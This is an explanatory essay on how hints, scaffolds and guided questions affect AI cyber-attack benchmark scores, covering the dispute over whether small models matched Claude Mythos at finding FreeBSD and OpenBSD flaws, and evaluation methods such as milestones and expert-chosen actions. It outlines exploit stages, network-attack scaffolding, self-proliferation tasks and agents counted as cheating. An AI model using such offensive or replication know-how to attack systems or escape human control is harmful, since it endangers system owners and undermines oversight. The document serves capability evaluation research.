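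Each level corresponds to a different attacker. A stranger would have only the address, while a former employee might also have a network map. The type and location of a web flaw are close to what a public description gives, so these hints are realistic for the 56 one-day flaws in the set but privileged for the 18 zero-day flaws. An average over all 110 flaws with hints therefore doesn't describe any single attacker.

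Scoring rules also affect how much a description appears to help. *AgentCyberRange* credits a web attack only if it uses a flaw on the evaluators' list. Agents found real flaws that weren't on the list, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, an image-generation program, but got no credit for them. This rule makes descriptions look more useful than they do in *CVE-Bench*, because an agent without a description gets no credit for finding a different way in.

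The limits on each run may also have lowered the scores. An agent had 150 steps for a web task, and the applications contained about seven listed flaws on average. On the networks, Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 runs for safety reasons, and Liu and colleagues excluded those runs. Its score of 15.0% therefore covers only the runs in which it did not refuse.

Other benchmarks have begun to require agents to find the flaw. *CyberGym* (2025) gave agents the code and a written description of each of 1,507 real flaws and asked them to reproduce the flaw. When it was released, the best combinations of model and scaffold succeeded about 20% of the time. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) has 920 tasks in which the agent must find the flaw itself, demonstrate it and write a patch.

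### Leading questions

Public vulnerability descriptions identify the flaw, but many don't explain how to exploit it. Cybench's subtasks give more help by leading the agent towards the solution one question at a time. In the unguided mode, the agent receives only the original task. In the subtask mode, it answers the questions in order, with one submission for each, and keeps its memory between questions.

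Zhang and colleagues report three scores from these two modes. The unguided score is the share of the 40 tasks that the agent solves alone. The subtask-guided score is the share in which it finds the flag after working through the questions. The subtask score gives credit for each question the agent answers, so an agent that answers four out of five gets 0.8 for that task.

| | Unguided | Subtask-guided | Subtask score |
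|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |

Guidance raised the success rate of four models, lowered that of three and left one unchanged. Each task is worth 2.5 points, so most of these changes amount to one or two tasks, and each model had only one attempt. An unguided agent could take 15 actions, while a guided agent could take five per question, which left only five for the last question. This shorter limit may have offset some of the benefit of the hints.

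The benefit is clearer in a second experiment, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had three attempts at each task in four scaffolds. Guidance never lowered the result and raised it by as much as 10 points. Without guidance, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, but with it Claude solved one that had taken people 2 hours and 3 minutes.

A guided success on such a task is poor evidence that the agent could attack a system alone, because attackers don't receive questions written by someone who has already broken in. But the questions help distinguish weak models. Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemini each solved three tasks unguided, yet Llama answered almost twice as large a share of the questions as Gemini did. When every model fails a task, they all score zero on the unguided test, but their answers to the questions show which ones identified the flaw,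 which can be an early sign of progress.

Some subtask questions only require the model to identify which file contains something, so o1-preview's subtask score of 46.8% doesn't mean that it completed nearly half of each attack.

### Partial credit without leading questions

A test can also measure partial progress without asking leading questions. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. It divides an attack into 16 capabilities in five tiers. The agent has to reach the faulty code, trigger the flaw, gain limited control inside V8, get past the protective boundary around it, and finally take control of the program. A grading program checks each capability. It leaves on the browser's normal protections, which some other benchmarks disable.

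The agent receives a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. This is a realistic one-day test, since attackers can study a published patch before users install it. But the patch makes the first tier trivial. All nine models reached the faulty code for at least 38 of the 41 flaws, and Lee and Brumley don't treat this as an achievement. Some patches also include a test that triggers the flaw, which may inflate results on the second tier.

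In the main condition, every model ran in the same simple scaffold for up to 300 turns. In a second condition, the scaffold added "nudges" to submit work if the model hadn't done so for 50 turns, to consolidate progress when three quarters of the turns were gone, and to continue if the model tried to stop early. In a third condition, GPT-5.5 ran in Codex. The table shows the number of flaws for which a model reached each tier in at least one of three runs.

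| | Triggered the flaw | Limited control | Past the boundary | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, nudged | 32 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 31 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, nudged | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, nudged | 38 | 37 | 27 | 16 |

The nudges contain no information about the flaw, and anyone could program a scaffold to send them, so they aren't privileged. Lee and Brumley still keep them out of the main score because models respond to them so differently. Nudging helped GPT-5.5 gain limited control in nine more cases, but halved Gemini's total. Technical faults may explain part of Gemini's drop, since about three times as many of its nudged runs ended early after a failed connection to the model. The nudges helped Mythos at one tier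 and hurt it at the next.

Lee and Brumley treat the simple scaffold score as a floor and the Codex score as a practical ceiling for a public model, because an attacker could use Codex too. For GPT-5.5, the two scores were close at the top of the ladder. The model ran its own code on one more flaw in Codex than in the simple scaffold, and each run cost about $10 instead of $51. But neither score is a strict limit, since GPT-5.5 got past the boundary for two flaws in the simple scaffold and only one in Codex.

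The choice of model mattered far more at the top. Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, ran its own code in 18 cases without nudges or Codex. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out after both *ExploitBench* and *AgentCyberRange*, so neither benchmark's published scores show what the best current models can do.

In all three conditions, Lee and Brumley still let the agent get help from the grader. The agent can submit its work as often as it likes, and the reply lists the capabilities it has demonstrated. The grader gives no explanation, and a skilled attacker could build similar checks on a private copy of the browser. But confirmation that a step worked was the most valuable kind of help for household robots, and nobody has measured how much it adds in this evaluation.

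### A command layer for whole networks

An agent attacking a company's network often has to move through several machines before it reaches anything valuable. Singer and colleagues built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines to test whether agents can do this. They first gave Claude Sonnet 4 an ordinary command line and a prompt written with a security expert. With five attempts at each network, it reached at least one important target on 3 of the 40.

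They then put a software layer called Incalmo between the model and the network. The model chooses among five high-level tasks, such as scanning the network or moving to another machine, instead of typing detailed commands. Conventional programs written by the researchers carry out each task. Other programs record what the model has discovered and suggest possible routes. With this layer, the same model succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks.

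The assistance gap is 85 points, but an attempt could count as a success without reaching every important target. Sonnet 4 reached all of them on only 9 of the networks, even with all five attempts combined. Its results with the layer were at least fairly consistent, since it succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks.

Ablations on ten of the networks suggest that the high-level tasks accounted for most of the layer's benefit. When Singer and colleagues removed them, none of ten models succeeded on any network. But that version also restricted the models to 19 fixed low-level actions, which may itself have hurt their performance, since models with an ordinary command line had succeeded on two of the ten networks. When the researchers kept the high-level tasks but removed the models' access to the records and suggested routes, the models succeeded on one to five fewer networks. Small models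 with the full layer succeeded on nine networks, seven more than larger models with a command line.

The programs that carry out the tasks resemble a household robot's executor. In a further trial on three networks, Singer and colleagues replaced all the programs with agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the system failed on all three. The 37 successes therefore show that Sonnet 4 could plan such attacks, but provide little evidence about whether it could carry them out unaided.

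Whether the layer is privileged depends on where its contents came from. The researchers have published Incalmo, so attackers can use it, and its programs don't contain the layout of any particular network. But Anthropic, which worked on the project with Carnegie Mellon University, says some of the tools were built with the test scenarios in mind and real networks would require new tools. The layer handles only known flaws, and the simulated networks had no defenders. A company deciding whether a model is safe to release might still want the higher score as an estimate of what attackers could eventually achieve.

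Newer models need Incalmo less. When Anthropic later compared models that had ordinary tools instead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped before it had found anything to attack, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the vulnerable application in about two minutes. Schneier (2026), in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, quotes an explanation that the newer model succeeded with such tools because it recognised a published flaw at once and wrote the code to exploit it without looking anything up. Withholding the public description from such a model would not turn an old flaw into a zero-day test, because the model has already learned what the description contains.

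## The dispute over whether small models matched Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. The company limited access to selected organisations because attackers might misuse the model. Within two days, the security company AISLE reported that small, cheap models could recover much of the same analysis. AISLE had shown those models the function that contained each flaw, so its test used a marked target.

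### How Anthropic searched

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a simple scaffold that puts a program and its source code in a closed container and prompts Mythos to find a security flaw. Mythos first rates each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. Separate agents then start from different files, highest rated first. They can read any code, run the program and test for possible flaws. A final agent reads each report and checks whether the flaw is real and important.

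The agents could also use AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects when a running program misuses memory. Carlini and colleagues call it a "perfect crash oracle", but it isn't privileged help, because anyone can run it on open-source software without knowing where the flaws are.

The dispute centred on two of the flaws. The first was in the file-sharing code of FreeBSD, an operating system. The code copied data from a network message into a space with 96 bytes left, although the message could supply up to 400. Over several hours, Mythos went through hundreds of files, found this flaw and wrote a working attack that gave full control of the machine.

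The second flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was subtler. Network connections label their data with 32-bit numbers that eventually wrap round to zero. OpenBSD checked the end of a range of these numbers but not the start. An attacker could choose a start so far away that two contradictory comparisons were both true, which crashed the system. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000 in total, and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be.

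### AISLE's test on isolated functions

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes how AISLE, the company he founded, tested eight models on the FreeBSD flaw. Each received the relevant function in a single prompt, with no tools. In the same prompt, AISLE told the models that the function handled login data from the network and that the length of that data came from the incoming message. All eight recognised the flaw. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

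The explanation probably helped, because the flaw is that the length is used without being checked. A model told that an outsider chooses the length only has to find the missing check.

The models' results differed much more on the OpenBSD flaw, even though some of AISLE's prompts contained hints such as "consider wraparound behavior". GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole flaw and proposed essentially the correct fix. Kimi K2 explained part of it, and Qwen3 32B called the code secure.

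Fort then asked the models how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. The prompt stated that one standard protection did not cover this kind of buffer and that another was switched off. Fort reports that every model correctly identified both facts, but the prompt had supplied them, so this is almost no evidence of ability. The models' own ideas for fitting an attack into the available space are better evidence, though AISLE did not test whether those ideas worked.

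### Recognising a flaw is one of four abilities

Finding and using a flaw in a large project takes several abilities:

- Recognition: seeing what is wrong with code that someone has already selected.
- Search: getting to that code among thousands of files.
- Rejection: judging harmless code to be harmless.
- Production: turning the discovery into a working result, such as an attack that runs.

AISLE's first test measured whether models could recognize a vulnerability in code they were shown, while Anthropic's FreeBSD result also required finding the vulnerability and producing an exploit. A model that passes the first test may still miss the same vulnerability when searching a full codebase, or may flag a lot of code that is fine.

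The evidence that Mythos was ahead of earlier models is strongest for producing working attacks. Carlini and colleagues gave it flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. Cloudflare, which tested Mythos on its own code, had seen earlier models describe an interesting flaw well but stop before showing that anyone could exploit it.

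Producing a working attack also helps reviewers reject false findings. In *Mythos* (2026), the founder of Semgrep, another security company, points out that a working attack proves the flaw is real, so reviewers can ignore whatever else the model has imagined.

### False alarms on the repaired function

After AISLE published its results, a reader named Chase Brower gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort called this a fair test and ran six models three times each on both versions. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code but raised a false alarm in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 were wrong in every run on the repaired code. The most common argument for these false alarms was that the length could be negative, which its data type does not allow.

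A short calculation shows why this matters in a large project:

share of reports that are real = real flaws reported / (real flaws reported + false alarms)

A project might have 10,000 functions, 10 of them flawed. A model that flags all 10 but also flags two thirds of the other 9,990 would raise 6,660 false alarms, and only about one report in 670 would be real. At an assumed 15 minutes per report, one person would need about 42 working weeks to check them all.

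A false-alarm rate of two thirds is probably too high for ordinary code, because a repaired function looks very similar to a flawed one and Fort thinks the prompt nudged the models towards finding something. But even at an assumed rate of 1%, there would be about 100 false alarms, and only one report in 11 would be real. For half the reports to be real, the rate would have to be about 0.1%. Asking the same model again might not help much, since three of the six repeated their mistake in every run.

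*Beyond True or False* (2026) also found this weakness when it tested ten models on pairs of flawed and repaired code. Fewer than 30% of responses reasoned correctly about both versions.

### Semgrep gives less help

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the same two flaws with less help. Five models had eight attempts at each flaw, first with the whole file and then with only the relevant function. The prompt was a plain request to find the vulnerability, which still revealed that there was one. The table counts the attempts in which a model's main finding was in the right function and explained at least part of the flaw.

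| | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

(These counts follow Semgrep's records of individual attempts, which differ slightly from its totals for DeepSeek and Qwen.)

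Isolating the function made a large difference. When given whole files, models often reported something else first. Opus 4.6 reached the right FreeBSD function in seven of eight attempts, but only after first reporting an incorrect finding.

Complete explanations were rare even with the function isolated. No model gave one for FreeBSD. For OpenBSD, Opus and Qwen each gave one and DeepSeek gave two, although one of DeepSeek's answers listed every part of the flaw and then concluded that the code was safe.

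Semgrep's conclusion that no model found either flaw without "extremely revealing hints" is stronger than these results support. A complete FreeBSD answer had to mention either the 400-byte limit, which is set elsewhere in the code, or the exact size of the overflow. A model could therefore have noticed the missing check and still not received full marks.

Semgrep's own experiment did not include the third level of help, a precise description of how the flaw works. Semgrep says that such a description makes the flaw reliably findable and that AISLE had provided one. That overstates the help AISLE describes giving for FreeBSD, which was background on the function and the source of the length. Semgrep's account fits the OpenBSD hint better, because the wraparound mentioned there is the step that makes the flaw possible.

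AISLE and Semgrep both tested DeepSeek R1. It recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time when given AISLE's background information, but without that information it explained part of the flaw in only three of eight attempts. Three of the other five answers were empty, and Semgrep marked more strictly than AISLE, so the missing information may not explain the whole difference.

AISLE, Semgrep and Anthropic all have a commercial interest in the answer. The Next Web reports that AISLE sells a vulnerability scanner. Semgrep sells software that checks code for security flaws, and Anthropic sells its models.

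### Can a scaffold do the narrowing?

AISLE disclosed the isolation. Fort wrote that the models' performance was an upper bound on what they would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. He also argued that a well-designed scaffold would narrow the context this way by itself, and that AISLE's and Anthropic's systems already did.

This is a serious argument, because a simple program can split a project into functions and show every one of them to a cheap model. The model is then sure to see the flawed function, even if no one knows where it is. The test left out all the other functions, which would cost money to check and could each raise a false alarm. The background information is a separate matter, because a scaffold would have to write it without knowing which details were important.

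AISLE soon built a scanner to test the idea. Fort's *System Over Model* describes its three stages: a cheap model writes a briefing on each file, a second request looks for flaws, and several rounds of sceptical review are meant to filter out false alarms. For the FreeBSD flaw, the scanner received the whole 1,653-line file. Three models were used in both this test and the earlier one.

| | Found flaw, function alone | Found flaw, scanner | Cleared repaired code, function alone | Cleared repaired code, scanner |
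|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The scaffold made the models miss the flaw more often, but it cut their false alarms on the repaired code from four in nine runs to one. The test counted only false alarms about the known flaw. AISLE also knew what the flaw was when it built the scanner, whose prompts focus on memory errors of this general kind.

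AISLE then scanned about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the system. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review. Staff used coding assistants to examine the 30 to 40 highest-scoring findings and reported several real bugs, one of which FreeBSD's maintainer had confirmed by the time Fort wrote. Fort said this scan and all the related experiments cost under $100, not counting people's time. The scan is much better evidence than the tests on isolated functions, because nobody had picked out the vulnerable code beforehand. It shows that a cheap model can find some new bugs, but not how many of Mythos's findings it would have reproduced.

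An outside test shows how much work the false alarms can create. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open models. With Gemma 4 31B, 30 findings survived review. One was a real but unrelated bug, and the famous flaw was not among them. With GPT-OSS-20b, 21 findings survived, and the flaw was again missing because the review rounds gave conflicting results on it.

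Both misses were partly bad luck. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 repeat scans of that file, and GPT-OSS's correct finding survived review in 11 of 14 repeats. An extra filter, which checked whether an attacker could reach the suspicious code, cut Gemma's 30 findings to five and kept the real flaw in all five tests. The author, who teaches a course on such systems, designed the filter knowing which finding it had to keep.

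Some of the best support for Fort's argument comes from larger models. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each received the right file and split it into chunks themselves, and a separate agent then examined each chunk. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, though it had never found it in Semgrep's whole-file test. GPT-5.4 didn't find it in any run. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw every time but got only partial results on flaws in FFmpeg and wolfSSL. Vidoc, which also sells security software, still chose the files, and its results don't include a count of false alarms.

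Giving a model the right file doesn't always enable it to find the flaw. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave models the right files for six flaws associated with Mythos. Claude Opus 4.7, a newer model than Vidoc used, rediscovered only the FreeBSD flaw, and only once, while Kimi K2 found none.

To establish AISLE's claim, researchers would need to run the same scaffold with a small model and with Mythos, on the same complete projects and with the same budget. They would have to settle the scaffold's design before anyone knew what flaws the projects contained. Reviewers would then check a random sample of the reports, without knowing which model had written them, and record the real flaws, the false alarms and the time spent on each. Repeating the test with Anthropic's scaffold would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the scaffold.

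A blind test on old flaws would be cheaper but can introduce its own bias. *Will It Mythos?*, a benchmark published on the blog *I've done some things* (2026), asks other models to find nine flaws that Mythos found, without hints. It includes a flaw only if Claude Opus can understand it when shown where it is. That rule keeps out broken tasks, but it also excludes any flaw that only Mythos could recognise.

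### How the conditions dropped out

Fort's summary mentioned the isolation but also said that eight models had detected Anthropic's flagship "exploit". The models had recognised the flaw, but none had built an attack.

On 13 April, *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, a post on Schneier on Security, said that AISLE had been "able to replicate the vulnerabilities that Anthropic found" with older, cheaper models. The post distinguished finding a flaw from exploiting it, but did not mention that AISLE had selected the code. A later post on the same blog, *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), narrowed the claim to "many of Anthropic's published anecdotes", but also did not mention this selection.

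The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* said in its headline that small models "hunt the same cybersecurity bugs". The article mentioned that Fort had supplied code snippets. But it credited the models with working out why FreeBSD's protections didn't apply, although the prompt had told them why, and it called their untested attack ideas "workable".

By June, a briefing for company boards from flyingpenguin (2026) stated that an open model at $0.11 per million tokens "reproduces the showcase find". That price covers recognising one flaw in a function someone has already picked out, whereas the cost of Anthropic's search covers an entire operating system.

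### Later comparisons on whole projects

By mid-2026, there was more evidence from complete searches. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos produced 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from independent firms, had checked 1,752 of those Mythos rated most serious and found that 90.6% were real. This rate is far better than the isolated-function test would suggest for small models, but it measures Mythos together with its scaffold and filters. It is also weak evidence about the less serious findings, most of which nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* describes noisy findings that needed heavy checking.

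Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and concluded that Mythos was a large advance in writing attacks, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The model's advantage in finding flaws was less clear, because Anthropic's partners had also started spending much more on the search. Epoch thought this advantage might lie mainly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

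In August, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) compared models on complete codebases with 144 known flaws of one type, which let a user open somebody else's records by changing an identifier. Mythos found 20 (13.9%), ranking 15th of 17 set-ups. Claude Opus 5 found 38.2%, and GLM 5.2, an open model, found 16.0%. But Mythos was available only inside Anthropic's security product, which looks for many types of flaw at once, and Semgrep scored Mythos's answers by a different method. GPT-5.6 Sol's result varied by a factor of 6.5 across three scaffolds, so Mythos's low rank may reflect its scaffold as much as the model.

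AISLE's later evidence consists mostly of flaws that software projects have publicly credited to it. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort claims that the company matches Mythos at finding flaws but not at writing attacks. He counts three credited flaws for each company in FreeBSD, and five for AISLE against one for Anthropic in one release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. These are real discoveries in complete projects rather than in the isolated functions tested earlier. The counts don't show how much either company spent or how thoroughly it searched each project.

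The closest thing to a direct comparison involved curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. In August, its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in it. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, reports that AISLE's system then submitted 29 findings, six of which became officially listed vulnerabilities. This is strong evidence that AISLE's system can find flaws that a Mythos scan misses, but it doesn't show that a small model can, because the system has used a range of models, including Anthropic's.

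## Dangerous-capability tests that add help on purpose

Companies and governments test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as attacking networks or helping to make biological weapons, before deciding how widely to release the models. These evaluators often want to know the most a model could do, so they may add help on purpose. If the model fails even with help, it probably can't do the task unaided. An assisted score would, however, mislead a customer who wants to know what a product does alone.

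### When failure is informative

Suppose evaluators give an agent a map of a company's network, a list of its flaws and a hint at every step, and the agent still can't break in. It would probably also fail without the map and the hints. Success under the same conditions would say much less about the agent alone, because the hints may have done the hard part. The inference from failure rests on four premises:

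- The help is at least as good as anything a real user could add.
- The help doesn't make the agent perform worse.
- The test allows every route that would work in reality.
- The model is trying, with enough attempts and computing budget to show its ability.

Real users can have better help than the evaluators did. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives the example of a model that had seemed poor at exploiting a set of software vulnerabilities. With a new scaffold from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

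Help can also hurt performance, as when descriptions of known flaws drew AutoGPT away from easier ones. If hints point towards one kind of attack, evaluators learn little about whether the model could have succeeded with another. And a model may fail because it refuses the task, or because the set-up discards its reasoning, as the standard ARC-AGI-3 set-up did.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* concludes that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) likewise models dangerous-capability testing as a source of lower-bound estimates. Both are right that no test can rule out a better scaffold being built later. Still, failure with strong help is better evidence of inability than failure without it, and people who must decide about a release without proof need such evidence.

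### Google DeepMind's milestones and expert choices

A pass-or-fail test gives little warning, because an agent that fails at the last step scores the same as one that fails at the first. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues, 2024) tried to measure how close an agent came to succeeding by adding help in stages. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) explains two of its methods and tests them on other tasks.

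The milestone method divides a task into subtasks that the agent must complete in order. The evaluators start each attempt as if the agent had already finished the earlier subtasks, using a solution written by a person. They then multiply the success rates:

chance of completing the task = chance of milestone 1 × chance of milestone 2 after 1 × chance of milestone 3 after 2 × …

If an agent completes each of a task's four milestones 10% of the time, it would complete the whole task once in 10,000 runs, which is too rare to measure directly. Evaluators can instead estimate that rate from 400 shorter runs, 100 at each milestone.

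If the agent can't complete a milestone, an expert helps by choosing its actions. At each step, the model proposes several actions, and the software lists them from most to least probable according to the model. The expert picks the first one that seems to make progress, and the agent continues from there. The expert never writes an action, so the model could have produced every action by itself, though perhaps very rarely.

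When even this fails, evaluators can write out a full solution and calculate the probability that the model would have found it, as Phuong (2024) explains in *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk about the work. Most tasks have many solutions, so the probability of one exact solution can be far below the model's chance of success.

### Counting the expert's help in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Three such questions can pick out one of eight options, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. An expert who chooses one of eight equally likely actions therefore supplies three bits. If some actions are more likely than others, the expert's choices supply fewer than three bits on average.

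DeepMind's formula does not treat the options as equally likely. If the expert picks the action in position i on the list, the cost is:

bits of help = log₂(i × (i + 1))

| Position of the chosen action | Bits of help | Assumed chance of choosing it unaided |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0 | 1 in 2 |
| 2nd | 2.6 | 1 in 6 |
| 4th | 4.3 | 1 in 20 |
| 8th | 6.2 | 1 in 72 |

The eighth action counts as more than three bits because the formula assumes that the model would rarely have chosen it. The bits add up over a task, and each one halves the estimated chance of unaided success. If the expert picks the first action, then the second, then the first again, the total is 4.6 bits, or a chance of 1 in 24.

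Even a step that the model would always get right adds one bit. If a task has ten easy steps and the expert accepts the agent's first proposal at each one, the agent still receives ten bits of "help" and an estimated success rate below 0.1%. Højmark and colleagues point out that adding trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world", can give it the same bit count as a hard one. As a result, no formula can reliably convert bits into success rates.

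### How far off the estimates were

Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on ten tasks that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o could solve at least occasionally, so they could compare the estimates with real success rates. They ran each full task and each milestone 100 times. The expert method had only three runs per task, with 16 proposed actions at each step. The table shows six of the tasks.

| Task | Solved by any route | Solved in the set order | Milestone estimate | Expert estimate |
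|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 96% | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |
| Analysing food sales | 95% | 73% | 76.9% | 5.5% |
| Calculating quantities of freon | 91% | 58% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Scavenger hunt through folders | 79% | 46% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 48% | 38% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| Modifying a program twice | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The milestone estimates were close to the real success rate when the agent had to follow the set order. When any correct final answer counted, the estimates were too low because the agents had other ways of reaching the answer. For seven of the ten tasks, the real rate was outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval. Only the result matters for a dangerous task, so an evaluator who treated the milestone estimate as a ceiling would have understated the risk.

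The expert estimates were worse. They were lower for the doubling task, which the model almost always solved, than for the programming task, which it almost never solved. The doubling task has eight milestones, and the formula gives 0.4% for eight first choices in a row.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to DeepMind's method. Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, a public version of some of the same tests, uses expert help only for milestones that the agent has failed in all ten unguided runs. Most of the tasks in the table would not have reached that stage. The programming task might have, and its expert estimate was too low by a factor of about four. One task and three runs can't show how the method performs on rare successes in general, but they give no reason to treat its estimates as an upper bound.

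Bit counts may work better for following progress on a single task. Phuong describes the aim as predicting the "time to trigger", or how long it will be before a model that fails a test today passes it. If an agent needs 30 bits of help in spring and 15 in autumn, evaluators get a warning that a pass-or-fail score would not give them. The comparison needs the same steps and preferably the same expert, since experts may disagree about which action makes progress.

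### Could an agent keep itself running?

DeepMind also used graded help to test self-proliferation, in which an AI system would obtain money and computers and keep copies of itself running without human control. Inspect Evals has ten of these tasks, including setting up an email account, installing a language model, creating a Bitcoin wallet, building a product, and editing a podcast so that a celebrity seems to ask for donations.

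The evaluators supply some resources that an independent agent would have to find itself. For installing a model, they provide rented cloud machines and an access token for Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. For training a smaller model from a larger one, they provide another token and a key to Google's AI service. An agent that fails with this help would probably also fail if it had to rent the machines itself, but an agent that installs the model hasn't shown that it can open an account with a cloud company and pay the bills.

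By default, a person also approves every action, because the agent could send spam, download malicious files or delete something. This approval doesn't help the agent if the person blocks only harmful actions, but if they also block harmless mistakes, they give the agent privileged feedback by telling it that a step was wrong.

Google's *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models, found that agents were not close to succeeding on most of its tasks about acquiring resources and improving themselves. That result is now only of historical interest. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025, METR still thought it very unlikely that OpenAI's agents would be capable of "rogue replication" within six months if progress stayed on trend, mainly because such an agent would have to evade law enforcement and fraud-prevention teams and be much more reliable.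 METR based this judgement on how agents had done in messy real-world settings, not on a replication test.

### METR's guidelines for fixing failures

Evaluators can also make failure better evidence that a model lacks a capability by first removing failures that have little to do with ability. METR published guidelines for this in 2024, with the aim of estimating what a model could do after a plausible amount of improvement by someone else, such as a thief who had stolen it or a user with clever prompts.

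The evaluators first improve the agent on practice tasks, then run it on separate test tasks and sort the remaining failures into three types:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. The model may refuse on ethical grounds, or a bug may cut off the instructions. Evaluators should repair these even during the final test, or count the run as a success.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. Evaluators should try to reduce these on the practice tasks but leave them alone in the final test.
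- Trade-offs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. A very careful agent may run out of budget, for example, while a hasty one makes mistakes. Evaluators may either repair these during the test or work on them beforehand and accept whatever remains.

METR's guidelines limit which facts an evaluator may add. They treat a failure as spurious if a note in every prompt could fix it, for example by giving today's date or explaining how the tools work, but as real if the model needed a hint that would help with only one task. This distinction is close to the one between good elicitation and privileged help, although METR was writing about safety rather than fair scores.

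Counting a refusal as a success can overstate ability, because a model that agreed to do the task might still have failed. Removing the refusal and running the task again takes more work but gives a more accurate result. METR also warns that if the score falls sharply when evaluators exclude or rerun some attempts, they may be gaming the test to make the model look safe. Its guidelines suggest asking another team to try to improve the score.

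METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the three types of failure are distinct in practice.

### Evaluator reports in 2025 and 2026

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how much of this later became routine. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The result was 2 hours 42 minutes. METR then looked for reasons why this might be too low:

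- Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes.
- Counting cheating as success gave 3 hours 50 minutes.
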